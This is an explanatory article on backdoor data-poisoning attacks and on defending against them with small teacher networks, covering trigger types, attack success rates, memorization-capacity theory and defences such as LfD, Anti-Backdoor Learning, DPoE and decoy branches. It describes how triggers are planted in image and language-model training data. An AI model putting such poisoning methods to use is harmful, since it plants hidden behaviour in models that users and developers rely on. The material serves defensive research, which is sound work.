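# Small Teacher Networks as a Defence Against Backdoor-Poisoned Training Labels

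## Backdoor attacks, distillation and what the teacher must do

A backdoor attack tampers with a model's training data so that the trained model gives an output chosen by the attacker whenever a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input. The model behaves normally on all other inputs. Anyone who trains on outside data, whether scraped from the web, crowdsourced or bought, is exposed to this attack.

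One proposed defence trains a small neural network, the teacher, on the tampered data and then uses its predictions to steer a larger network, the student, away from the false labels. *Learning from Distinction* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced one version, called LfD. The obvious worry is that the teacher trains on the same false labels it is supposed to protect the student from.

### One poisoned image

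CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, has 50,000 training images of ten kinds of object, including dogs and cats. Suppose an attacker takes a dog picture, puts a small white square in the lower right corner and changes the label from "dog" to "cat". The attacker does the same to a few thousand pictures of ships, trucks and horses, then returns them all to the dataset. Each altered picture is a poisoned sample. It carries the trigger (the square) and the target label ("cat"), the class the attacker wants the model to assign to any image with the trigger.

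Training then runs as usual. For each image, the network outputs a probability for every class, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label. Once the network has begun to recognise dogs, it tends to output "dog" for the patched dog too, because thousands of clean dog pictures carry that label. Its loss on the patched dog is therefore high, since that picture is labelled "cat". Using the animal's shape to reduce this loss would raise the loss on all the clean dogs. Using the white square avoids this problem, because the square appears in every poisoned sample, always with the label "cat", and in almost nothing else. The weight updates therefore link the square to "cat". (A big enough network could instead memorise the poisoned pictures one by one, but that would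 not carry over to new images, so the attacker would gain nothing.) The finished model still classifies ordinary dogs as dogs, but it classifies any picture with the square as a cat.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, were the first to demonstrate this in deep networks. On handwritten digits, they used a single bright pixel as the trigger and tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over an untampered network, while the backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images. They then built a traffic-sign detector that labelled more than 90% of stop signs bearing a sticker as speed limits. The backdoor also worked on a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note attached, which the detector labelled a speed limit with 95% confidence. A buyer who checked either model on held-out clean images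 would not have detected the backdoor.

The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has poisoned. Experiments commonly use 10%, or 5,000 images out of 50,000. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off for the attacker. A low rate makes the backdoor stealthier but harder to plant, while a high rate makes it stronger but can damage the model's ordinary performance. In practice, low rates are often enough. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021), four of six attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded almost every time at a rate of 0.5%.

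The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target label. For $N$ such inputs $\hat{x}_i$, a model $f$ and a target label $y_t$,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[f(\hat{x}_i) = y_t].$$

The test should include only patched images from other classes. If it included patched cats, a perfect, clean model would score 10% on ten equally common classes just by recognising the cats.

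Clean accuracy is accuracy on test inputs without a trigger. A defence needs both a low ASR and high clean accuracy, because a model that never outputs "cat" has an ASR of zero but misclassifies every cat.

### The triggers

A defence that copes with a white square may fail on something subtler, so researchers test against several families of trigger. The patch is the oldest. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, introduced the blended image, in which the attacker mixes a faint picture $k$ (they used a Hello Kitty cartoon) into the whole of a normal image $x$:

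$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x.$$

The attacker can choose a small $\alpha$ for the training images to avoid notice, and a larger one at test time to activate the backdoor. Chen and colleagues also tried eyeglasses as a trigger on a face-recognition system. Adding around 50 poisoned samples to a training set of roughly 600,000 gave an ASR above 90%. They counted a prediction only if the model gave it a probability over 0.85. Their attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data.

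*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends every poisoned image slightly and in the same way, without adding any content. The attack draws random shifts for a coarse grid of points, interpolates them into a smooth field over the whole picture and moves the pixels accordingly. In an inspection test, people misjudged 28% of the images, against less than 8% for each of four older triggers. Networks trained on the warped images alone tended to learn pixel-level artefacts of the resampling instead of the warp itself. Nguyen and Tran therefore added images with other, random warps and their *true* labels, so the training set contains some warped images with false labels and some with correct ones.

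The triggers so far apply the same pattern or distortion to every poisoned image. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) instead use a neural network to hide the same short string of text in each image as faint noise that varies with the image. If $G(x)$ is the poisoned version of image $x$ and $T(G(x))$ is the trigger inside it, their definition requires $T(G(x_i)) \neq T(G(x_j))$ for any two different images.

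In these experiments the attacker also changes the label, which makes them dirty-label attacks. In a clean-label attack the poisoned samples keep their true label, so the attacker stamps the trigger only on pictures that really are cats. This achieves little by itself, because the network can recognise the cat without the trigger. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) gets round this by first altering the images so that they still look plausible to a person but are hard for a network to classify, which makes the trigger easier to learn than the cat's features. This is a difficult case for a defence designed to pull the student away from false labels, because the poisoned samples are correctly labelled.

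Backdoor attacks on text use three main kinds of trigger. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) tests all three, each time with 10% of the samples from non-target classes poisoned. A word trigger inserts a rare token, and a sentence trigger appends a fixed phrase. A syntactic trigger is a sentence structure rather than a fixed set of words. The HiddenKiller attack, for example, paraphrases the text into an unusual structure while keeping its meaning. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes the usual template as a subordinate clause, a comma, a noun phrase as subject and a verb phrase. "The audience left after the film" might become "When the film ended, the audience left".

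### Distillation, and distillation in reverse

The teacher's influence on the student comes from a technique called knowledge distillation. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, developed it to compress large models into small ones. A classifier ends in a list of raw scores $z_i$, one per class, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

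$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it flattens the distribution. For example, a network with three classes might give a picture of a dog the scores 5 for dog, 2 for cat and 0 for truck. At $T=1$ the probabilities are about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01. At $T=4$ they are about 0.57, 0.27 and 0.16, which makes it much easier to see that the network rates this dog as more like a cat than a truck.

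These full distributions are the teacher's soft predictions, and they contain more information than a single label. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a picture of a BMW. A good model gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one, so even its unlikely answers show which classes it finds similar. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) points out that high probabilities for two classes can also mean that an image lies near the boundary between them. A student that imitates the soft predictions learns these relations as well as the teacher's answers.

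The usual loss for the student adds two terms. With $y$ the given label, $p^S$ and $p^T$ the probabilities of student and teacher, a subscript $T$ for probabilities at the raised temperature, and $\lambda$ the weight on the teacher,

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}(y, p^S) + \lambda\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}(p^T_T \,\|\, p^S_T).$$

CE is the cross-entropy on the label. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the student's distribution matches the teacher's and grows as the two differ more. Hinton and colleagues write the second term as a cross-entropy too, but this only adds a term that depends on the teacher alone, so the student's training is the same. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the gradients from the soft predictions, which shrink as $1/T^2$. Without it, changing the temperature would also change the balance between the terms.

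*Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) explains that at $T=1$ the formula trains the student on a single target that blends the label with the teacher's prediction. For the patched dog, suppose that $\lambda = 0.8$ and that the teacher outputs 0.7 for dog and 0.2 for cat. The target for "cat" is then $0.2 \times 1$ from the false label plus $0.8 \times 0.2$ from the teacher, or 0.36, while the target for "dog" is $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$. The student's target now favours the true class although the label in the dataset is still wrong, but with a small enough $\lambda$ it would favour "cat".

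In ordinary distillation the teacher is the better model. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network on handwritten digits, and it made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained on its own, and 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft predictions. Part of this improvement came from what the teacher had learned from shifted copies of the digits, which the student never saw. So a student can pick up behaviour that its own training images would not have taught it. This helps when the behaviour is good generalisation, but if the teacher responds to a trigger, its soft predictions can pass that response on too.

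The backdoor defence distils in the opposite direction, from a small network to a large one. The teacher is usually less accurate than the student, but it is supposed to help because it failed to learn the backdoor. Hinton and colleagues added the label term to the loss because the labels were correct and giving them a small weight helped. On a poisoned sample, the same term pushes the student towards the backdoor.

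### What the defender knows

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in their survey *Backdoor Learning*, distinguish three ways a backdoor can get in: through someone else's dataset, training platform or finished model. The small-teacher defence addresses the first. The attacker can change only the data, and the defender controls everything after that, including the choice of network, the loss and the length of training. This makes it a training-time defence, which tries to train a clean model on poisoned data instead of repairing a finished model. Some attacks come from papers that assume a stronger attacker (Gu and colleagues let theirs run the whole training process), but experiments on training-time defences borrow only the trigger and leave the training to the defender.

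In the setting of *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, the defender controls training but does not know how many samples are poisoned or how they are distributed. The aim is still to train a model as good as one trained on clean data. There may be no poisoned samples, in which case an aggressive defence only does harm. The defender may also have no trusted data, meaning samples known to be free of poison.

A researcher who plants a trigger can tune the defence until the measured ASR is low, but a real defender does not know the trigger and so cannot measure the ASR. Any held-out set drawn from the same source may also contain poison. Settings that need tuning against a known attack, such as the size of the teacher or the value of $\lambda$, are therefore less useful in practice than they appear in experiments.

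### The teacher's task

When an image of a patched dog is labelled "cat", the teacher must put more probability on "dog" than on "cat", even though training repeatedly showed it that image and penalised it for not predicting "cat". The teacher must therefore fail to fit the poisoned samples. If it does fit them, its soft predictions repeat the false label, and both terms of the student's loss favour the wrong label. With a teacher that gives 0.95 to "cat", the blended target in the example above would be 0.96 "cat", and a larger $\lambda$ would not help.

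The teacher must fail to fit the poisoned samples while still fitting the clean ones, so failing to fit isn't enough by itself, since an untrained network fails on both. A low-capacity network, one too small to fit everything in its training set, will also get some correctly labelled samples wrong, such as a dog at an odd angle or half hidden behind a fence. To the defender, these hard clean samples look just like poisoned ones, because the teacher disagrees with the label in both cases. The defence works only if most of the samples the small network fails to fit are poisoned.

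Researchers disagree about whether a small network trained on poisoned data makes a clean teacher. One position is that it does, because the regular patterns of the clean majority use up its limited capacity. LfD builds on this idea, and Manoj and Blum's *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) offers a theory in which a learner's vulnerability depends on how much irrelevant data it can memorise. A second position is that a small network learns the trigger first, because a trigger such as a white square is far easier to detect than a dog. In support of this, Li and colleagues' *Anti-Backdoor Learning* reports that the loss on poisoned samples falls much faster than the loss on clean ones in the first few epochs. A third position is that no teacher of any size is reliable without trusted data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) supports this by arguing that nothing in the dataset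 itself distinguishes a trigger from an ordinary feature that happens to predict the label well.

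## The case for a small network as a clean teacher

The case for a small teacher starts from what a backdoored classifier has to contain. It runs in four steps:

1. A backdoor is a second rule (a white square means "cat") that the network stores beside the real task.
2. Storing the second rule takes capacity beyond what the real task uses.
3. A small enough network has no capacity to spare, because the clean majority of the data uses all of it.
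4. The small network's prediction for a patched dog therefore leans towards "dog", and a larger student can learn from that prediction instead of the false label.

The idea of two rules side by side fits Gu and colleagues' finding in BadNets that adding a backdoor hardly changed the error on clean images. Once the teacher leans towards "dog", correcting the student is simple arithmetic, as the blended targets above showed. Most of the doubt is about capacity. Manoj and Blum's *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* proves, in a simplified setting, that a backdoor needs spare capacity. Whether a small neural network lacks it has to be tested by experiment, and LfD is the obvious place to look for evidence.

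### LfD as published

The abstract of *Learning from Distinction* describes a low-capacity teacher model and a "dynamic weighting strategy" that controls how the teacher guides the student. Dynamic weighting means changing, by sample or over the course of training, how much the student follows the teacher rather than the given label. A defender would want this because, with a fixed weight, the student copies the teacher's mistakes on hard clean samples as readily as its corrections on poisoned ones.

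Sun and colleagues tested the method on three image datasets: CIFAR-10, GTSRB (a German benchmark of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes), and a subset of ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs).

| Dataset | ASR with LfD | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.67% | under 1% |
| GTSRB | 6.14% | under 3% |
| ImageNet subset | 1.42% | under 1% |

An ASR of 0.67% on CIFAR-10 may mean that no backdoor is left. A clean classifier that gets 6% of its test images wrong, with errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, will assign about 0.67% of the images from other classes to any given target label even without a trigger.

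The GTSRB result is harder to explain this way. If a clean network misread 5% of the signs and its errors were spread evenly, it would assign only about 0.12% of all signs to each of the 42 wrong classes. The true baseline could be higher for some targets, because similar signs, such as speed limits, are more often confused with each other. Still, 6.14% looks like the result of a backdoor that partly survived. The abstract gives only one figure per dataset, so it is unclear whether every attack worked occasionally or one attack worked much of the time.

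These results are good, but they are indirect evidence for the capacity argument. If that argument is right, the *teacher* should have a low ASR, but the abstract's figures are for the finished student. The abstract also does not specify the teacher's architecture, the training schedule or the weighting rule, and it reports no ablations (reruns with one component changed or removed). The two most useful ablations would be a full-sized teacher with the same weighting, and a small teacher with a fixed weight. If the full-sized teacher did equally well, the results would be due to the weighting rather than the teacher's size.

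The numbers also come from a single group. The publisher's page for *Learning from Distinction* listed no citations, and therefore no independent replications, as of 13 February 2025. The paper had been out for less than four months by then, so the lack of citations is weak evidence about whether the method works.

*Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation* (2024) describes a related design for language models, in which a small model teaches a larger, poisoned one to unlearn its backdoor. The small model is clean from the start, so the method is relevant to whether a small model can correct a large one, but it doesn't support the harder claim that a small model stays clean when it trains on poisoned data.

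### Memorization capacity

The theory of spare room starts with a two-class task, such as telling dogs from cats. A true classifier $h^*$ gives every picture its correct label. The learner picks a classifier from a hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$, the set of all classifiers it can represent. For a neural network, $\mathcal{H}$ contains every function that some setting of its weights can produce.

Manoj and Blum assume that $h^*$ belongs to $\mathcal{H}$, so some setting of the weights labels every input correctly. They also assume that each class makes up at least 2% of the data and that the learner uses empirical risk minimisation, choosing a member of $\mathcal{H}$ with the fewest errors on the training set. In their framework, a trigger is a function that alters an input without changing its true label, such as adding a white square to a picture of a dog.

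The attacker adds $m$ triggered pictures from one class, all labelled as the other. The attack succeeds if it meets two conditions. First, some classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ must fit all the clean and poisoned samples without error. Second, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the classifier the learner picks must give the target label to at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of new triggered inputs, however many clean samples the learner has.

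Memorization capacity measures how much a class can learn on top of the real task. Take $k$ non-empty sets of inputs $X_1, \ldots, X_k$ that do not overlap. The class can memorize them if, for every one of the $2^k$ ways of choosing a label $b_i$ for each set, it contains a classifier $\hat{h}$ with

$$\hat{h}(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\hat{h}(x) = h^*(x)\right] = 1,$$

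where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of normal data. The memorization capacity is the largest such $k$. For example, let $X_1$ be dogs with a white square and $X_2$ dogs with a yellow dot, and suppose that neither ever turns up in normal data. If the class contains classifiers that are right on all normal pictures and produce each of the four combinations of labels for the two sets, its capacity is at least two.

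In the main theorems, only sets that a permitted trigger can produce count towards the capacity. A successful backdoor attack exists if this capacity is at least one, but no attack can meet the attacker's conditions if it is zero. With a capacity of $k$, the attacker can plant $k$ backdoors at once, each with its own trigger.

The capacity can never exceed the VC dimension, a standard measure of a class's flexibility, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. This is because taking one point from each of the $k$ sets gives $k$ points that the class can label in all $2^k$ ways. A model class with a low VC dimension therefore has little room for backdoors, which is encouraging for a small teacher, although an attacker needs only one backdoor.

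The theorem also gives a number of poisoned samples that is enough for the attack:

$$m = \Omega\left(\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

The size of the clean dataset does not appear in the formula, so the attack can work at a tiny poisoning rate if the dataset is large enough. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at 0.05, and ignoring the constant factor hidden by the $\Omega$, the formula gives about 2,000 poisoned samples for a class with a VC dimension of 100 and about 260 for a class with a VC dimension of 10. These are numbers of samples that suffice, so the true requirements may be lower. Still, the bound suggests that a simple class with any spare capacity could learn a backdoor from fewer samples than a complex one. Shrinking the teacher network therefore helps if it removes all the spare capacity, but may backfire if a little remains.

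### Room in a linear classifier

Spare capacity is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each input coordinate by a weight, adds the results and outputs the sign of the total.

Suppose the inputs have two coordinates, but the second is always zero in normal data. The first runs from −2 to 2, and its sign is the true label. The weights (1, 0) classify all normal data correctly, and so do the weights (1, 4), because the second weight is always multiplied by zero.

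Now the attacker takes some negative points, adds 1 to their second coordinate and labels them positive. The weights (1, 0) misclassify all of these points. With weights (1, 4), the point (−2, 0) still scores −2, which is correct, but its triggered version (−2, 1) scores −2 + 4 = 2 and is classified as positive, as the attacker wants. The first weight stores the real task and the second stores the backdoor. A learner that minimises training errors can reduce them by moving from (1, 0) towards (1, 4), and the move adds no errors on the clean data.

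Manoj and Blum generalise this. If the normal data occupy only $s$ of the $d$ available dimensions, and the true classifier's decision boundary is some distance (a margin) from the data, then the memorization capacity of linear classifiers is at least $d - s$. With $d = 100$ and $s = 10$, the capacity is at least 90, and the VC dimension limits it to at most 100. An attacker could therefore plant 90 separate backdoors in a model with 100 weights, far fewer weights than any neural network would need to classify photographs.

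The attacker does not need to know which ten dimensions the data use. A random direction of length 1 in 100 dimensions has, on average, a tenth of its squared length inside those ten, so about 0.32 of it lies along the data and 0.95 outside. If the margin is wider than 0.32, adding this direction to an input typically leaves the true label unchanged while giving the learner a new signal to learn. Manoj (2025) shows in his doctoral thesis, *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*, that this works with high probability once $d$ is of the order of $(s + \log(1/\delta))/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the margin. More unused dimensions therefore make it easier to find a working trigger at random, and this is the part of the theory that most favours LfD.

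The same linear classifiers, with the boundary passing through the origin, have zero memorization capacity when the data fill a solid region instead of a thin slice. In two dimensions, for example, the data might fill a disc centred on the origin, with a line through the middle separating the classes. Any other line through the middle mislabels the points in a wedge of the disc. Normal data land in every wedge with nonzero probability, so no other classifier of this kind labels all of the data correctly, and no attack can satisfy the attacker's conditions.

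This result also holds in 100 dimensions, so a linear classifier with 100 weights has a capacity of at least 90 on one dataset and zero on another. The difference comes entirely from whether the normal data leave any part of the input space empty.

Natural photographs leave much of the input space empty. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), and almost no natural photograph has a crisp white square in one particular corner. Real images don't lie in a flat slice of that space, as they do in the linear example, so the bound of $d - s$ does not carry over directly. But the example makes it hard to believe that a convolutional network can't learn to respond to a white square merely because it has fewer parameters than usual.

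### From the theorem to an undersized network

Manoj and Blum describe a setting in which shrinking the model clearly reduces its guaranteed capacity for backdoors. The data are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and the classifier can switch between the two labels a limited number of times. If the real task needs $s$ switches and the learner allows up to $d$, the capacity is at least $(d-s)/2$, rounded down, because relabelling an isolated point takes two switches, one to change the label and one to change it back. With $s = 3$ and $d = 13$, the learner has room for at least five backdoors. If the defender cuts $d$ to 3, this lower bound falls to zero.

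LfD's intuition works well here, but only because the defender reduced the learner to exactly the right size. With $d = 2$ the learner can no longer express the real task, and with $d = 5$ it can express a backdoor again. A defender facing an unfamiliar dataset does not know $s$, and for photographs no one knows what unit to measure it in.

Another of their results is closer to what the small teacher is meant to do. They again take a linear classifier, but limit the total size of its weights instead of their number. The limit is just loose enough for the learner to separate the clean data by the widest possible margin. The trigger may move each input by at most that margin. Given enough clean and poisoned samples, no classifier within the limit can fit all of them with the required margin, so some loss always remains. The learner therefore has enough capacity for the real task but too little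 for the task plus the poison, as LfD requires. However, the theorem does not show *which* samples the learner fails to fit, and this matters most for a teacher.

An undersized neural network is in a worse position, because all the theorems assume that the model class contains the true classifier. A low-capacity network, chosen because it can't fit every sample, probably violates that assumption, and the question becomes which samples it fails to fit.

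A small invented example shows how this can go badly. The training set has 900 clean pictures of dogs and cats, plus 100 patched dogs labelled "cat". The network is so small that it can use only two features. Ear shape sorts 80% of the pictures correctly, so with this feature alone the network gets 180 clean pictures wrong. It also classifies 80 of the patched dogs as dogs, which counts as 80 more errors because their label is "cat", for a total of 260 training errors.

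The network can use one more feature. If it uses the snout, it fixes, say, 60 of the clean pictures but does not reduce the errors on patched dogs, which leaves at least 200 errors. If it uses the white square, it fixes all 80 errors on patched dogs and leaves 180, so it learns the square. The network ends up with a working backdoor, and every sample it fails to fit is clean, whereas the student needs a teacher that fits the clean samples and fails to fit the poisoned ones.

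With ten patched dogs instead of 100, the network learns the snout rather than the square and stays clean. Using the ears alone gives 188 errors. Adding the square reduces this to 180, while adding the snout reduces it to about 128. A tight limit on capacity can therefore favour either rule, depending on how many samples carry the trigger, how much capacity it takes to detect the trigger, and how much the next-best real feature would reduce errors.

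By the formal definition, the attack on this small network fails even in the bad case, because the attacker's conditions require some classifier in the class to fit all the clean and poisoned samples without error, and this network can't fit even the clean ones. The impossibility theorem has the same limitation. When the capacity is zero, no attack can meet all the conditions, but a learner that can't fit every sample may still assign the target label to many triggered inputs. The theorem therefore gives little assurance to a defender who cares about the measured ASR.

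This theory also uses "memorization" in an unusual sense. Research on neural networks generally uses the word for fitting individual training samples, including odd ones. Manoj and Blum cite work which holds that a large share of the examples in real datasets are atypical, and that a model has to memorize these to do well on new data. Their own measure counts only what a class can memorize beyond the real task, so the capacity to fit an unusual but genuine dog image does not count as spare. Shrinking a network does not separate the two kinds of capacity, so a network too small to memorize poisoned dog images may also be too small to learn genuine but unusual ones, such as dogs behind fences.

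Theory supports one part of LfD's approach. Manoj and Blum show that, under suitable assumptions, learning a classifier that resists backdoors and filtering the poison out of the training set are nearly equivalent problems. A method for one gives a method for the other, up to a factor of two in the share of poison it tolerates. If this carries over to LfD, a teacher whose disagreements steer the student correctly is in effect identifying the poisoned samples, even though the student never has to delete any.

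However, they make the generous assumption that the learner knows the full family of possible triggers, such as all sufficiently small changes to an image, and can train against the worst of them for every sample. They tested this defence, called adversarial training, on handwritten digits. The loss that remained after training rose with the share of poisoned samples, so a defender could take a high loss as a warning and inspect the data. LfD's defender has no list of possible triggers and relies instead on the teacher's small size.

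The theory also describes only the final classifier, and assumes that it is the one with the fewest errors. A real network learns through many small updates, and its training may stop early, so two networks with the same capacity can differ in which rule they have learned by then. For a teacher trained on poisoned data, the order in which it learns the dog and the white square may matter more than whether it has the capacity to learn both.

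## The case that small networks learn the trigger first

The main argument against a small teacher is that networks learn easy patterns first. If the trigger, such as a white square, is easier to learn than a dog, a network with little capacity should learn the trigger before almost anything else and may never learn the harder dogs. A small network would then be the worst choice of teacher, because it would fit the false labels best.

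In this view the trigger is an extreme case of a shortcut, an easily learned feature that predicts the label in training without being part of the real task. A few filters in the first layer can detect a white square, whereas recognising a dog takes many layers of features. The square also predicts the label "cat" more reliably than any real feature of a cat, such as pointed ears, which some dogs have and some pictures of cats don't show.

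Networks usually update their weights on small batches of images, which also favours the square. In a batch of 128 from a dataset with 10% poison, about 13 images carry the square, and they all push the weights in nearly the same direction. The batch also contains about a dozen clean dogs, but these differ in breed, pose and background, so their effects on the weights partly cancel out. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason networks fit poisoned samples so quickly.

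An attacker could try to evade any defence that relies on networks learning the trigger first by choosing a trigger they learn slowly. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li and colleagues argue that this would not help the attacker, because a trigger that is hard to learn either fails or requires much more poisoned data. Zhu and colleagues tested a version of this attack by optimising faint triggers to keep a network uncertain about the poisoned samples for as long as possible. The attack success rate was 99.99% in an undefended network, but their defence reduced it to zero. They attribute this to the optimised triggers losing much of their effect when a new network starts from different random weights.

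### How fast the loss falls

The best evidence on the order of learning comes from Li and colleagues. For each of nine attacks, they trained WideResNet-16-1, a 16-layer convolutional network at the narrowest width of its family, on CIFAR-10 with a 10% poisoning rate. They tracked the average cross-entropy loss separately on clean and poisoned samples. A network that guesses evenly among ten classes has a loss of about 2.3, while a loss near zero means the network is almost certain of the given label.

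In all nine cases, the loss on poisoned samples fell much faster than the loss on clean ones during the first few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set). For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned samples was almost zero after two epochs. The exceptions were SIG, a clean-label attack that overlays a wave pattern on the image, and two feature-space attacks, FC and LBA, which optimise the poison against a network's internal features. FC and LBA slowed the fall somewhat, but the network still fitted their poisoned samples faster than the clean ones. The loss generally fell faster for stronger attacks, and for the BadNets patch it also fell faster at higher poisoning rates.

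This is a serious problem for a small teacher, because its soft predictions would repeat the false labels. Stopping the teacher's training early would not help, because after two epochs the network has learned the square but still makes low-confidence predictions for many of the dogs.

Li and colleagues warn that this finding can't be turned into a defence by simply deleting the samples with the lowest loss early in training. The curves show averages, and some poisoned samples still have a high loss. A strong attack can succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned samples left in the dataset. Waiting longer would mean deleting clean samples as well, since many of them also have a low loss after about 20 epochs.

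With the BadNets patch, only 26% of the 500 samples with the lowest loss were poisoned after 20 epochs of ordinary training on CIFAR-10. That is better than the 10% expected from a random draw, but a defender who deleted those samples would mostly delete clean data. The share was 21% on a subset of ImageNet and 89% on the GTSRB traffic sign dataset.

Their remedy changes the loss during the early epochs. If $\ell$ is the ordinary loss on a sample and $\gamma$ is a floor, which they set to 0.5, training minimises

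$$\mathrm{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell.$$

Training is normal while a sample's loss is above the floor, but below it the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. Clean samples tend to stay near the floor, while poisoned samples fall below it because the network fits them quickly. With this change, every sample in the lowest-loss 1% was poisoned on all three datasets. The method then trains the network to *increase* its loss on those samples, which breaks the link between the trigger and the target label.

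### Weak models that absorb the bias

If a weak model learns the shortcut first, a defender can train the larger network to learn what the weak model has missed, rather than to imitate it as a teacher. Researchers had already used this idea on language datasets with accidental shortcuts. For example, if the word "not" appears mostly in sentence pairs labelled as contradictions, a model could score well by looking for "not" without comparing the sentences.

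*From Shortcuts to Triggers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to model such biases without knowing what they are. Utama and colleagues (2020) trained a model briefly on less than 1% of the data. Clark and colleagues (2020) and Sanh and colleagues (2021) instead trained a low-capacity model on the full training set. Both approaches assume that a weak model will learn the shortcut and little else.

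Liu and colleagues turned this into a backdoor defence for text, called Denoised Product-of-Experts (DPoE). They take the first few layers of a pretrained language model, BERT in most of their experiments, and use them as a "trigger-only" model. The full-sized network is the main model. For each training text, the trigger-only model outputs class probabilities $b$ and the main model outputs $p$. DPoE combines them into a single prediction:

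$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p + \beta \log b).$$

With $\beta = 1$, this multiplies the two probabilities for each class and rescales the results so they sum to one. A larger $\beta$ gives the trigger-only model more influence. Training compares $\hat{p}$ with the given label and updates both models together. At test time the defender uses only the main model.

This protects the main model by shrinking its updates on poisoned examples. For instance, a negative film review might contain the rare token "cf" and carry the false label "positive". If the trigger-only model has already learned the token and gives "positive" a probability of 0.95, while the main model is still at 0.5, the combined prediction is 0.95. The update to the main model's score for "positive" is proportional to one minus this number, or 0.05. It would be 0.5 if the main model trained alone, so the push towards the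 backdoor is ten times weaker. On a clean review where the trigger-only model gives each class 0.5, the combined prediction equals the main model's own, and the main model learns at full strength.

Backdoors differ from ordinary dataset bias because the poisoned examples have the wrong labels. A sentence pair containing "not" usually has the correct label, so the main model should still learn from it, but whatever the trigger-only model leaves unexplained in a poisoned review is noise. DPoE therefore adds a technique for training on noisy labels. Liu and colleagues compared four such techniques, including one that gives less weight to samples on which the trigger-only model is confident, and found that none was consistently best.

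The trigger-only model also helps with tuning, which is difficult for a defender who doesn't know the trigger. After training, the defender collects samples whose labels have a very high probability under the trigger-only model and a low probability under the main model. Most of these should be poisoned, so the defender can use them in place of a triggered test set to choose settings such as $\beta$.

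In one test, Liu and colleagues mixed word, sentence and syntactic triggers in a dataset of offensive tweets. An undefended model had an ASR of 98.86%. DPoE with one of the denoising techniques reduced this to 5.88%, close to the 4.90% of a model trained on clean data. If the trigger-only model had stayed clean, as LfD's teacher is supposed to, the main model would have had to fit the poisoned labels itself. DPoE's success is therefore evidence that shallow models can learn triggers readily, at least in this setting.

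### Traps and decoys in image networks

In *Trap and Replace*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022) apply a similar idea to images. They divide the network into a stem, which contains most of the parameters, and a light classification head with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. A second head is trained to reconstruct the original image from the stem's output. Training minimises the classification loss plus a weighted reconstruction loss.

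Reconstruction forces the stem to preserve visual detail, so it is less able to specialise in the trigger. The classification head has no such constraint and learns the link between the trigger and the target label. The defender then discards both heads, freezes the stem and trains a new classification head on a small set of trusted data. LfD does not require trusted data, so the two methods suit different defenders.

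The reconstruction task seems to be essential. Wang and colleagues report that without it the stem also overfits to the backdoor, so a small head alone doesn't keep the trigger out of the large stem. Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Suppressing Model Shortcuts*, found something similar with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. Weakening certain skip connections in a trained ResNet-18 reduced the ASR faster than clean accuracy, but suppressing all of them during training had almost no effect on the ASR, because the network could learn the trigger through its other parts.

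Zhu and colleagues' decoy method, Trapping and Removing, gives the trigger a separate route through the model. Before training, the defender adds a small branch that runs from the input image to the final classifier, in parallel with the main network. After training, the defender removes the branch in the hope of removing the backdoor with it.

A preliminary experiment placed a two-layer decoy beside a WideResNet-16-1 and averaged their predictions with equal weight. Over the first five epochs, the decoy had a higher attack success rate and lower clean accuracy than the main network under all five attacks tested. After one epoch with the BadNets patch, the decoy's internal features grouped most of the poisoned images into one tight cluster. In the main network, poisoned images were more spread out and often lay near their true classes. This is nearly the opposite of LfD's premise, because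 the backdoor affected the larger network less.

They also compared how strongly training pushed on the outputs of the two branches. At the start, the pushes were about equal. Within six epochs, poisoned samples pushed on the decoy over 20 times more strongly than on the main network for the BadNets patch, and over 1,000 times more strongly for two clean-label attacks. For clean samples, the ratio stayed close to one.

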